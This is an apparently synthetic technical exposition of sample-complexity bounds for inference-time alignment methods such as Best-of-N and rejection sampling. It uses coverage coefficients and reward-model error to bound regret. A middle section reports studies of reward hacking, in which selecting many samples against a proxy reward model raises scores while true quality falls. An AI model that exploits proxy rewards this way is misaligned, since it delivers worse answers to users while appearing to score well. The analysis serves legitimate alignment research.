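# Coverage coefficients and lower bounds on the sample complexity of inference-time alignment

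## What does it mean to align a model by choosing among its samples?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt, and each answer it returns is a random draw from that distribution. Answers to the same prompt therefore vary in wording and often in quality. Inference-time alignment methods make use of this variation by drawing several answers, without changing the model's weights, and using an automatic estimate of quality to choose which one to return. The main alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the same kind of estimate to retrain the model.

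Best-of-N is the simplest method in the family and one of the most widely used. It draws N answers, scores each with a reward model (a second network, usually trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better), and returns the highest-scoring one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as using the reward model to rerank answers instead of using it for training. Best-of-N needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

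The score only approximates the quality. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) defined this problem mathematically, and precisely enough to prove what any method of this kind can and cannot achieve.

### The objects in the problem

The language model is the base policy, π_ref, where "policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for any rule that assigns probabilities to answers. Given a single prompt x, the model produces answer y with probability π_ref(y | x). Real models generate one token at a time, but the theory treats a whole answer as a single object.

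Every answer has a true reward r*(x, y), a number between 0 and some maximum R_max. It might measure whether a program passes its tests, or how helpful a person would find a reply. The selection method has no access to r* and uses the reward model's score, r̂(x, y), instead. This is true even on a maths benchmark, where the experimenters know the right answers and can compute r* afterwards. Huang and colleagues take r̂ as given and ask how best to use it.

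In this notation Best-of-N is two lines long:

Draw y₁, …, y_N independently from π_ref(· | x).

Return the y_i with the largest r̂(x, y_i).

Suppose N is 4 and the scores are 0.62, 0.71, 0.94 and 0.55. Best-of-N returns the third answer. If the true rewards are 0.60, 0.72, 0.10 and 0.55, the user receives the worst of the four.

To judge a method one needs something to compare it with. The obvious yardstick is the best answer that exists, but the base policy might produce that answer once in a trillion draws, and then no method that works by drawing answers will find it. Huang and colleagues therefore compare against a comparator, π*, a hypothetical better policy that the analyst is free to pick. Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy:

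J(π) = E[r*(x, y)], with y drawn from π.

The regret of a selection method, whose answers follow some distribution π̂, is then

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂).

If the comparator's average true reward is 0.85 and the method's is 0.80, the regret is 0.05. We are free to choose the comparator π*, but the guarantees get weaker as it moves away from what the base policy tends to produce. Expected true reward is a contested measure of performance. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer the win rate, the probability that a method's answer beats a reference answer in a pairwise comparison.

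The last ingredient is the quality of the reward model. Huang and colleagues measure it by the reward-model error ε_RM, the root mean squared difference between score and true reward:

ε_RM² = E[(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²], with y drawn from π_ref.

Because that definition averages over answers drawn from the base policy, a mistake on a rare answer adds little to the error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two reward models both have an error of 0.01 under this definition. The first is off by 0.01 on every answer. The answer it scores highest has a true reward at most 0.02 below that of the best answer in the pool, however large the pool. The second is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, where it gives a worthless answer a score of 1. Such an answer turns up about 0.1% of the time among 10 draws and about 63% of the time among 10,000. When it does, Best-of-N will return it unless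 some other answer also scores 1.

Measuring error this way is still practical because developers commonly fit reward models to answers sampled from the base policy, so training reduces roughly this quantity. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter measure may exist, in which case their bounds are more pessimistic than necessary.

### Counting samples instead of computation

In the sample-and-evaluate framework, a method may draw N answers to the prompt and observe each answer's probability π_ref(y_i | x) and score r̂(x, y_i). It has no access to the weights or internal activations of either network. Its query complexity is N, the number of answers it draws. Best-of-N fits this framework, though it ignores the probabilities. Rejection sampling, which accepts or discards each answer at random according to a computed weight, also fits.

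The number of samples, N, is a more lasting measure of computation than running time, which depends on the size of the networks, the hardware and the length of the answers. A theorem about any of these would soon be out of date. For a given pair of models and answers of roughly similar length, the work of generating and scoring grows in proportion to N.

Counting queries also lets us prove impossibility results. A method cannot return an answer it never drew or learn that answer's score. So if two situations differ only in answers that N draws will probably miss, no method can reliably tell them apart. Optimisation theorists have long used the same approach, counting how often an algorithm evaluates a function instead of timing it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) had already applied it to language models that grade their own answers, and its lower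 bounds also depended on how much probability the base model gave to good answers.

The sample-and-evaluate abstraction excludes methods that steer an answer while the model is still writing it, such as beam search, and methods that read the model's internal representations. Huang and colleagues list the second kind as an open direction, so their impossibility results do not apply to every inference-time method.

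### How close, and at what cost

Given these definitions, the problem is to determine how close the chosen answer can come to the comparator and how many samples it takes to get that close.

They are separate because different things limit them. The first is limited by reward-model error, which sets a minimum regret that no amount of sampling removes. With unlimited draws, a method could learn π_ref and r̂ completely and still not know r*. It could not distinguish two worlds with the same base policy and reward model but different true rewards, so it would behave identically in both and might do badly in at least one of them.

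For the second question, we can assume instead that the reward model is perfect. If the base policy produces a good answer once in a thousand draws, a method that draws ten samples will nearly always miss the good answers. A 95% chance of drawing at least one takes about 3,000 draws. The obstacle here is the base policy, and more samples do help.

With Best-of-N, it is a bad strategy to draw as many samples as the compute budget allows. Past some point, extra samples can make the returned answer worse, instead of leaving its error at a floor set by the reward model.

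### Reward hacking

In this failure, called reward hacking, a method raises its reward-model score without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer in a large pool is likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

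Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI reported an early example of performance falling when too many samples are drawn. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, and trained a verifier to predict whether a proposed solution was correct. With a six-billion-parameter model, picking the top-ranked solution worked better as the number of solutions per problem rose to about 400, but performance began to fall beyond that. They suggested that a wider search eventually turns up solutions that fool the verifier.

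The first careful measurement followed a year later. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. On most of these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then ran Best-of-N against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. Their fitted curve was

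R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the base policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it on a run up to N = 60,000, so it was a prediction and not just a fit. The β term, which causes the decline, shrank smoothly as the proxy grew.

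The study's weak point is that it uses a gold reward model as the ground truth. This model is the same kind of network as its proxies, so it may share errors with them that people would not make. All the reported experiments also used a single family of prompts. Gao and colleagues raise both concerns.

The effect persists in recent work, though it is less universal than the early papers might suggest. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran Best-of-N on GSM8K with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and a small public reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Their explanation is that a reward model is fairly accurate on typical answers, but a larger N brings in more atypical ones, some of which score highly because of formatting or other surface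 features.

However, in *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model and found only six, all involving code generation, in which the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. But their pools of 32 answers per prompt are too small to show a decline that begins at N = 100. In a separate test on two maths benchmarks, with 256 answers per problem and four reward models that saw both question and answer, they found no statistically supported decline. So practitioners cannot assume that Best-of-N will go wrong or rule it out by testing at small N.

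### One set of numbers

For a concrete example, let rewards run from 0 to 1, let the reward-model error be 0.01, and let the coverage coefficient C be 16. C measures how much probability the base policy gives to the comparator's answers. Loosely, C = 16 means that a typical answer from the comparator is sixteen times as likely under the comparator as under the base policy; the exact definition comes next. 16 is also the smallest coefficient for which Huang and colleagues state their general lower bound on regret.

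Regret, reward-model error and coverage are all defined for a particular prompt. A reward model with an average error of 0.01 on a benchmark may have an error of 0.001 on one question and 0.05 on another, and the N that suits the first may be far too large for the second. Someone running the model usually doesn't know these values for a given prompt.

The lower and upper bounds also both concern the worst case. For a lower bound, a selection method is fixed first, and an adversary then picks a true reward, a reward model with the permitted error, and a comparator with the permitted coverage to make that method do badly. An upper bound has to hold for every reward model with the stated error, including one whose mistakes are all on the answers Best-of-N is most likely to pick. Real reward models can have much less harmful errors. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that ArmoRM, the largest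 reward model they tested, gave to correct and incorrect answers for one GSM8K problem. The highest-scoring incorrect answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so Best-of-N with enough samples would always return a correct answer on that problem.

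## How does the base model's coverage set the number of samples needed?

With a perfect reward model, Best-of-N does worse than the comparator π* only when none of its N samples is good enough. The number of samples it needs depends on how the base policy's probabilities compare with the comparator's, and there are several ways to measure this.

### Four measures of coverage

All of them start from one ratio. For a fixed prompt, which the notation below leaves out, write

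w(y) = π*(y) / π_ref(y).

The comparator must not use answers that the base policy can never produce, since w would be infinite on them. The average of w over the base policy's answers is 1, so w can be large only on answers that are rare under the base policy.

The coverage coefficient, as Huang and colleagues define it, is the average of w over the comparator's answers:

C = E[w(y)], with y drawn from π*.

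The uniform coverage coefficient is the largest value of w:

C_∞ = max over y of w(y).

The coverage profile is the share of the comparator's answers on which w is at least M:

Cov_M = P[w(y) ≥ M], with y drawn from π*.

The excess-mass divergence adds up the comparator probability that lies above M times the base probability:

E_M = Σ max(π*(y) − M·π_ref(y), 0), summed over all answers y.

C and C_∞ are single numbers, while Cov_M and E_M are curves that fall as M grows. Despite their names, a large value of any of these quantities means that the base policy covers the comparator badly.

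A few inequalities connect them, and each takes a line to prove.

- C ≤ C_∞, because an average cannot exceed the maximum.
- Cov_M ≤ C/M. The answers with w ≥ M contribute at least M × Cov_M to the average that defines C. (This is Markov's inequality.)
- E_M ≤ Cov_M. Only answers with w > M count towards E_M, and each adds π*(y) − M·π_ref(y) where Cov_M would count the whole of π*(y).
- E_M ≥ ½ Cov_2M. On answers with w ≥ 2M, the subtracted term M·π_ref(y) is at most half of π*(y).
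- E_M ≤ C/(4M). Since (w − 2M)² cannot be negative, w − M is at most w²/(4M), and averaging that over the base policy's answers gives C/(4M).

The third and fourth together mean that the coverage profile and the excess-mass divergence curves determine each other to within a factor of two in height and in M.

C is also closely related to the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Sriraman and Block define it as the average of (w − 1)² over the base policy's answers. Expanding the square gives C − 2 + 1, so C = 1 + χ². Some papers put a factor of one half in front of the average, which gives C = 1 + 2χ² instead. Both conventions use the symbol χ², so comparing bounds from two papers requires checking which one each paper uses.

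### Two examples

Suppose the base policy solves a maths problem one time in sixteen, and let the comparator be the same policy restricted to its correct answers. The restriction multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 16. So w = 16 on every answer the comparator can give, and C = C_∞ = 16, which is one way to get the coverage coefficient of the running example. Cov_M equals 1 up to M = 16 and 0 after that, while E_M falls linearly as 1 − M/16, reaching zero at M = 16.

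With a perfect reward model, Best-of-N fails here only if all N draws are wrong, which has probability (15/16)^N. This probability is 36% at N = 16 and first falls below 5% at N = 47.

Suppose a comparator behaves like the base policy except on one answer, which the base policy gives with probability 0.00001 and the comparator gives with probability 0.01. For that answer, w = 1,000, so it contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to C. The other 99% of the comparator's probability is on answers with w of about 0.99, which contribute about 0.98. So C is about 11, but C_∞ is 1,000.

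C and C_∞ rank the two comparators differently by how hard they are to match. By C, the base policy covers the rare-answer comparator slightly better than the one-in-sixteen comparator, but by C_∞ it covers the rare-answer comparator about sixty times worse. For most purposes, C better reflects the difficulty. Copying the rare-answer comparator exactly would take thousands of draws, but with rewards between 0 and 1, the rare answer can contribute at most 0.01 to expected reward. A single draw from the base policy therefore already comes within 0.01 of the comparator's expected reward. In the one-in-sixteen example, a single draw leaves a regret of 15/16.

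For long answers, the gap between C and C_∞ can become very large, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a comparator makes each token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely, then w for that answer is about 190 million. For this reason, Sriraman and Block consider a bounded ratio an unlikely assumption, at least when rewards take more than two values. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the comparator distributes its probability over all the correct answers in proportion to their base probabilities, w is one over the success rate regardless of answer length, as in the one-in-sixteen example.

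A model's coverage coefficient depends on the comparator. If the comparator is correct half the time instead of always, w drops to 8 on the correct answers and rises to about 0.53 on the wrong ones, so C drops from 16 to about 4.3. Best-of-N can then match the comparator with 11 draws.

### Picking one of n samples

These definitions are useful because they predict how many draws a method needs. The link comes from an older problem in statistics, which is how to pick one of n independent draws from one distribution so that the pick behaves like a draw from a different distribution.

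Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951, draws answers from the base model and accepts each answer y with probability w(y)/M, where M is a number at least as large as C_∞. The chance of drawing and accepting y is π_ref(y) × w(y)/M = π*(y)/M, so accepted answers follow the comparator's distribution exactly. Each draw has a 1/M chance of acceptance, so the chance that all n draws are rejected is at most exp(−n/M). With n = M log(1/δ) draws, the method therefore produces an accepted answer with probability at least 1 − δ, but it is impractical if M has to be 190 million.

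In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) studied rejection sampling when a small error is acceptable. They measured the error by total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, two policies at distance ε differ in expected reward by at most ε, so a bound on the distance also bounds regret.

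The lower bound applies to every rule that picks one of the n draws, including randomised rules and rules that use the exact π* and π_ref. The proof has two steps.

For any set A of answers, the rule can return a member of A only if at least one of the n draws is in A, which has probability at most n × π_ref(A). So the rule can increase the base policy's probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of n.

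Second, let A be the set of answers on which w is greater than n. The comparator puts probability π*(A) on this set and the rule can put at most n × π_ref(A) on it. The difference between the two is exactly E_n, by the definition of the excess-mass divergence. Therefore

distance from the comparator ≥ E_n.

In the one-in-sixteen example with 8 draws, E_8 = 1 − 8/16 = 0.5, so no rule can achieve a distance below 0.5. The best achievable distance is (15/16)^8, or about 0.60. The bound is lower because it doesn't account for the chance that several draws land in A, which wastes some of them.

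A modified form of rejection sampling nearly reaches this bound. Pick an M smaller than C_∞, accept y with probability w(y)/M when w(y) is at most M, and always accept it when w(y) is larger. The accepted answers no longer follow π* exactly, because the rule has capped the ratio at M, but their distance from π* is at most E_M. Each draw now has a (1 − E_M)/M chance of acceptance. Adding the two sources of error gives

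distance ≤ E_M + exp(−n(1 − E_M)/M).

The second term shrinks quickly once n is a few times M. So n draws achieve an error of about E_M for some M that is smaller than n by only a logarithmic factor. The lower bound for n draws is E_n.

Sriraman and Block use this capped version. They also show that no policy whose ratio to π_ref never exceeds M can be closer to π* than E_M, the distance the capped version achieves. The original proof by Block and Polyanskiy instead discards every answer with w above M. This puts the target at distance Cov_M rather than E_M, which makes little difference because the two curves follow each other closely.

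### What C guarantees, and what KL divergence guarantees

E_n gives the sharpest answer, but computing it requires the whole distribution of w. Theorems usually assume only a bound on some average of w, and the number of draws needed then depends heavily on which average is bounded.

If we know C, we can use the inequality E_M ≤ C/(4M) to choose M = C/(4ε), which is enough to bring the excess mass down to ε. The number of draws is therefore proportional to χ²/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Block and Polyanskiy show that this cannot be improved in general. In their construction, the comparator puts probability 2ε on an answer that has base probability ε/n, and otherwise follows the base policy. Then w = 2n on that answer and E_n = ε, so n draws cannot get closer than ε. The comparator's coverage coefficient is about 4εn, so n is about C/(4ε), the same expression as before.

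If we know only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL = E[log w(y)] with y drawn from π*, the number of draws needed becomes roughly exp(KL/ε). An answer with comparator probability ε and ratio w adds ε × w to the coverage coefficient C, so a bound on C keeps w below C/ε. The same answer adds only ε × log w to the KL divergence, so a bound on KL lets w grow as large as about exp(KL/ε), and finding such an answer takes about that many draws.

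The table gives the number of draws that Best-of-N needs with a perfect reward model for the one-in-sixteen example and for two comparators built as just described. One comparator has the same C as the example, and the other has the same KL divergence (log 16, or about 2.77). Each comparator earns reward 1 on its rare answer and 0 on everything else.

| Comparator | Regret 0.1 | Regret 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
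| One-in-sixteen example (C_∞ = 16) | 36 | 72 |
| Hard comparator with C = 16 | 41 | 378 |
| Hard comparator with KL = log 16 | about 1.35 million | about 2 × 10^60 |

Cutting the regret by a factor of ten doubles the number of draws needed when the ratio is at most 16, and multiplies it by about nine when only C is fixed at 16. When only the KL divergence is fixed, the same cut takes the task from needing many draws to being impossible.

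KL divergence alone does not show whether a comparator is easy or infeasible to match. The one-in-sixteen comparator has a divergence of 2.77, the same as the comparator in the last row, yet Best-of-N matches it to within 0.01 with 72 draws. The formula exp(KL/ε) also omits constants in the exponent that greatly affect the result. At ε = 0.1 it gives 16^10, about a trillion, against the 1.35 million in the table. It shows how fast the required number of samples grows, but it should not be used to set that number.

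The hard comparators in the table differ by column because the construction depends on ε. Block and Polyanskiy prove that a single comparator can be hard at every accuracy, under a mild technical condition and with a slightly weaker rate. They also show that bounding the average of a higher power of w makes the count depend less on ε, because higher powers penalise large ratios more. For instance, a bound on the average of w³ over the base policy's answers gives a count that grows like 1/√ε instead of 1/ε. A bound on total-variation distance alone guarantees nothing, since it allows the comparator to use answers that the base policy never produces.

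For language models there is a further reason to be wary of KL. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out that the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it generally grows with the answer's length. A count of exp(KL/ε) then grows exponentially with length, even when the model is close to the comparator at every individual token. They give the conversion between the two quantities as

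Cov_M ≤ KL / log(M/e), for M of at least e,

where e is the base of natural logarithms. It is nearly exact in the rare-answer example. The KL divergence there is about 0.059, so at M = 1,000 the bound is 0.01001, and the true value is 0.01. In the one-in-sixteen example at M = 16 the bound is above 1 and so says nothing at all. The same authors describe the coverage profile as a refinement of KL: the profile records how log w is spread over the comparator's answers, while KL records only its mean.

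### From sampling to Best-of-N

So far the target has been to imitate π*, and rejection sampling needs to know w to do that. Best-of-N does not know w, but with a perfect reward model this turns out not to matter. Give Best-of-N and the rejection sampler the same batch of N draws. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest true reward in the batch, so it does at least as well as the sampler, whichever answer the sampler picks. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is therefore at most the sampler's distance from the comparator:

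regret of Best-of-N ≤ E_M + exp(−N(1 − E_M)/M), for any M of at least 1.

One run of Best-of-N competes with every comparator at once in this way, including the ones nobody thought of.

Chen and colleagues show the corresponding result for the coverage profile when a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. Their profile also averages over prompts, so Cov_M is the probability that w ≥ M when both the prompt and the comparator's answer are random. If Cov_M is at most ½ and N is at least 2M log(1/ε), the regret of Best-of-N is at most Cov_M + ε.

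They also prove a converse, that for any base policy, any comparator and any N of at least 2, there is a right-or-wrong reward for which the regret of Best-of-N is at least ½ Cov_2N. In the proof, an answer is correct exactly when w ≥ 2N, so the comparator is correct with probability Cov_2N. A single draw from the base policy is correct with probability at most Cov_2N/(2N), so N draws include a correct answer with probability at most ½ Cov_2N. The regret is at least the difference, ½ Cov_2N. The same argument applies to any method that picks from N draws. Together, the two results show that the regret of Best-of-N is of the order of Cov_N, up to constants and a logarithmic factor in N.

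Suppose that on a made-up benchmark, the base policy solves half of the problems with probability 1/2 per attempt, another 40% with probability 1/50, and the last 10% with probability 1/10,000. Let the comparator be the base policy restricted to its correct answers on each problem, so that it always answers correctly. Then w is 2 on the easy problems, 50 on the medium ones and 10,000 on the hard ones, and Cov_N is the share of problems on which the base policy's success rate is 1/N or less.

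| N | Cov_N | Regret of Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The regret follows the profile but changes more gradually. Going from 10 to 100 draws mostly solves the medium problems. Going from 100 to 1,000 solves the rest of them but then helps very little, because the only remaining problems need around 10,000 draws each. An average such as C would hide this pattern. On this benchmark C is about 1,021, and a tenth of the problems account for nearly all of it.

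Chen and colleagues describe good coverage as both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed, but the necessity result holds for some reward function, not for every one. Suppose the base policy is right half the time, and we choose a comparator that always gives the correct answer in one particular wording, which the base policy uses once in a million draws. Cov_M is then 1 for every M up to a million, which suggests very poor coverage. Yet Best-of-N does very well with ten draws, because other wordings earn the same reward. The lower bound would apply only if the verifier accepted just that one wording. So a bad coverage profile can mean that the task is hard for the base policy or that the analyst chose an unhelpful comparator. When the verifier only marks answers right or wrong, we can avoid the problem by using the base policy restricted to its correct answers as the comparator.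 Coverage on a single prompt then reduces to the success rate.

### At least M samples, even with perfect scores

The results above concern expected reward. Does a change in how we measure performance remove the need for so many draws? Proposition 1 of Sriraman and Block shows that it does not, at least for win rate. They define regret as the comparator's win rate minus the method's, with both win rates measured against answers from the base policy. For any M of at least 2 and any target regret δ below ½, they show that there is a problem with these properties:

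- the reward model is perfect, so r̂ = r*;
- E_M = 0, so the comparator's ratio to the base policy never exceeds M;
- any method in the sample-and-evaluate framework with regret of at most δ needs on the order of M draws, up to logarithmic factors.

Problems like the one-in-sixteen example are enough to see where such a bound comes from. Let the base policy be correct with probability 1/M, and let the comparator always be correct. Against a random answer from the base policy, a correct answer wins whenever the opponent is wrong and ties otherwise, which gives it a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M). A wrong answer can at best tie with another wrong answer, so its win rate is ½ − 1/(2M). The difference is exactly ½, whatever M is. A method that draws N answers has nothing correct to return with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, so its win-rate regret is at least

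½ × (1 − 1/M)^N.

Getting this down to 0.05 takes 36 draws for M = 16 and about 2,300 for M = 1,000. The excess-mass divergence at M, E_M, is zero in both cases, which is the best possible coverage at level M. So a problem with E_M = 0 can still require many draws. A few times M draws are enough, and problems like these need roughly that many.

Sriraman and Block call this a computational lower bound because, when r̂ = r*, the regret of Best-of-N goes to zero as N grows, and the only obstacle is the compute needed to draw the samples.

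## What is the best any method can do with an imperfect reward model?

An imperfect reward model leaves some regret that no number of draws can remove, and Huang and colleagues put a lower bound on it. Their Proposition 2.3 applies to any selection method and any base policy. For any number C that is at least 16 and no larger than the highest coverage coefficient possible with that base policy, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε_RM and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most C such that

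regret ≥ ¼ √(C · ε_RM²).

The bound does not depend on the number of draws, N. In the running example, √(16 × 0.0001) is 0.04, so the bound is 0.01. Doubling the reward-model error doubles the bound, and so does multiplying the coverage coefficient by four.

### One good set among sixteen

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Divide the base policy's answers into sixteen sets, each with total probability 1/16. The reward model scores every answer 0.50, but the true reward is 0.54 for answers in one set and 0.50 for all others. The reward model is off by 0.04 on one sixteenth of the answers and exact on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.04²/16 = 0.0001 and ε_RM is 0.01. Let the comparator be the base policy restricted to the 0.54 set. Its coverage coefficient is 16 and its expected true reward is 0.54.

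There are sixteen versions of this problem, one for each choice of the good set. The base policy and the scores are the same in every version, so a selection method behaves the same way in every version too. Its probabilities of returning an answer from each of the sixteen sets add up to 1, so for at least one set that probability is 1/16 or less. If that happens to be the good set, the regret is at least

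0.04 × 15/16 = 0.0375.

A million further draws would not help, since every one of them would come back with a score of 0.50.

With K sets instead of sixteen, the good set can be better by ε_RM × √K without changing the mean squared error, and the regret becomes (1 − 1/K) × √(K · ε_RM²). The rarer the good answers are, the larger the reward model's error on them can be for the same average error. At ε_RM = 0.01, the true reward of a set with base probability 1/100 can exceed its score by 0.1. For a set with base probability 1/10,000, the gap can be 1, which is the entire range of rewards, so with a reward model error of 0.01 there is no guarantee against a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 10,000.

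### Risks on both sides

Some base policies don't split into sixteen equal sets, so a second example uses only one set S of unusual answers, with a total base probability of 0.01. The reward model again scores every answer at 0.5. Answers in S are actually worth 0.6 in one version of the problem and 0.4 in the other, while all other answers are worth 0.5 in both. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 in both versions.

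When S is good, a comparator with coverage coefficient 16 can return answers from S with probability 0.395. When S is bad, the comparator simply avoids it, which takes a coverage coefficient of only 1.01. A method that returns answers from S with probability s then has a regret of

0.1 × (0.395 − s) if S is good, and 0.1 × s if S is bad.

Whatever s is, one of these is at least 0.0197, because a cautious method does poorly when S is good and a bold one does poorly when S is bad.

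The general proof by Huang and colleagues has the same two cases, depending on the method's own coverage coefficient, which measures how far its answers have moved from the base policy. If that coefficient is more than C/8, they make the true reward low on the answers the method favours and use the base policy as the comparator, so the method does worse than a single random draw. If it is C/8 or less, they use a comparator that mixes the base policy with one concentrated on very rare answers, and make the true reward high on answers that comparator favours and the method does not. Both the factor of ¼ and the requirement that C be at least 16 come from the first case, where the regret is at least ε_RM × √(C/8 − 1), because C/8 − 1 is at least C/16 only when C is 16 or more.

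This proof has a gap for some extreme base policies because it lets the true reward take any real value, although the problem limits rewards to between 0 and R_max. For example, if a base policy has only two possible answers and one has probability 10^−12, a comparator with coverage coefficient 16 can return the rare answer with probability at most about 0.000004. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward of a single draw from the base policy is within about 0.000004 of the comparator's, far below the 0.01 that the proposition gives.

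The example with the set S shows that the bound still holds with rewards between 0 and 1 as long as some set of answers has a base probability between 4ε_RM² and 1/C (0.0004 and 0.0625 for the running numbers). On a rarer set, the reward model's mistake would have to exceed the range of rewards. On open-ended prompts, a language model has so many possible answers that such a set very probably exists. The bound can fail on a prompt such as "What is 2 + 2?", where one answer may have nearly all of the probability.

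### From error on the base policy to error on the comparator

No one can raise this lower bound by more than a constant factor. The reason is a standard inequality that converts the reward model's average error on the base policy's answers into its average error on another policy's answers. Statisticians call this kind of conversion a change of measure. Take any policy π, let w(y) be its ratio to the base policy, and let C_π be its coverage coefficient. Then

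E[|r̂(y) − r*(y)|], with y drawn from π,

= E[w(y) · |r̂(y) − r*(y)|], with y drawn from π_ref,

≤ √(E[w(y)²] · E[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]), with y drawn from π_ref,

= √(C_π · ε_RM²).

The first step rewrites an average over π as a weighted average over π_ref. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because averaging w² over the base policy's answers is the same as averaging w over π's answers, which gives C_π. So a reward model with an error of 0.01 on the base policy's answers has an average error of at most 0.04 on the answers of a comparator with coverage coefficient 16.

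The inequality becomes an equality when the size of the error is proportional to w. This happens in the example with sixteen sets, where w is 16 and the error is 0.04 on the good set, and both are zero everywhere else. At the other extreme, coverage makes no difference if the reward model is off by 0.01 on every answer, because its average error on the comparator's answers is then also 0.01.

To get from errors to regret, split the regret into three parts:

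- the comparator's average true reward minus its average score;
- the comparator's average score minus the method's average score;
- the method's average score minus its average true reward.

The first part is at most √(C · ε_RM²). The second is zero or negative if the method's answers score at least as well on average as the comparator's. The third is at most √(C_π̂ · ε_RM²), where C_π̂ is the method's own coverage coefficient. So if a method matches the comparator's average score while keeping its own coverage coefficient at C or below, its regret is at most

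2 √(C · ε_RM²),

or 0.08 in the running example. With unlimited draws, one such method is to return answers from whichever policy has the highest average score among all those with a coverage coefficient of at most C. The pessimistic method that Huang and colleagues propose achieves a bound of the same order with a finite number of draws.

The best possible worst-case regret at C = 16 and ε_RM = 0.01 is therefore between 0.01 and 0.08. For base policies that split into sixteen equal sets, the lower bound rises to 0.0375.

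The square root depends on each answer having its own reward. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) drops this assumption and allows general preferences, under which people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It measures failure by the duality gap, which is zero for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The best achievable gap is proportional to the coverage coefficient instead of its square root, and this coefficient is not tied to a single comparator. A linear dependence is plausible because a preference involves two answers. If the error is an average over pairs drawn from the base policy, the change of measure contributes a factor of C for each answer, and the square root of their product is C.

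### When there are too few draws

With a limited number of queries, a method's regret can be much larger than the minimum set by Proposition 2.3. For any reward-model error ε_RM up to ¼ and any N up to a constant multiple of 1/ε_RM, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 (Theorem 4.2). Every method that uses at most N queries on this problem has a regret of at least order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. When N is below 1/ε_RM, 1/N is larger than the reward-model error.

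The construction numbers the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on. From each answer to the next, the base policy's probability falls by a factor of four and the comparator's by a factor of two, so w doubles. To keep w finite, the doubling stops after about log₂(1/ε_RM) answers, after which w stays constant. With ε_RM = 0.01 and a cut-off at answer 7, some of the probabilities are as follows.

| Answer | Base policy | Comparator | Ratio w |
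|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.125 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.0029 | 0.031 | 11 |
| 7 | 0.00018 | 0.0078 | 43 |
| 8 and above, together | 0.000061 | 0.0078 | 128 |

Each of the first seven answers adds one third to the coverage coefficient C, and the remaining answers together add 1. So C is about 3.3, although C_∞ is 128.

The adversary then uses N to choose which answers are valuable. Suppose N is 32 and the adversary gives answers 7 and above a true reward of 1 and the rest 0. The comparator returns a valuable answer with probability 1/64. The base policy does so with probability 1/4,096, so 32 draws include a valuable answer with probability at most 1/128. The regret is therefore at least 1/64 − 1/128 = 1/128. If the method doubles its draws to 64, the adversary starts the valuable answers at 8, and this lower bound only halves. The adversary can keep raising the starting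 point until it reaches the cut-off, which is why the theorem limits N to about 1/ε_RM.

The original construction differs slightly in that the valuable answers are worth a little more than ½ and the reward model makes small mistakes throughout. The argument works without those mistakes, because even with a perfect reward model, a method would rarely have a valuable answer to choose.

### How the number of draws depends on coverage

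Theorem 4.2 does not show how the number of draws depends on C, because the coverage coefficient in its construction is only of order log(1/ε_RM) and the bound ignores logarithmic factors. C does play a role in a simpler problem, which we work through below with a calculation that is not in the paper by Huang and colleagues. We reuse the hard comparator of Block and Polyanskiy, but now fix the number of draws and find how much regret remains.

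Let a set of good answers have a base probability of 0.0004 and a true reward of 1, while all other answers have a true reward of 0. The reward model is perfect. The comparator returns a good answer with probability 0.08 and otherwise behaves like the base policy. One hundred draws include at least one good answer with probability

1 − 0.9996^100 ≈ 0.039.

No method can have a higher expected reward than this, and the comparator's is 0.08, so the regret is at least 0.041.

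For the general form, let the comparator return a good answer with probability a and the base policy with probability b. Then N draws include a good answer with probability at most N × b, and

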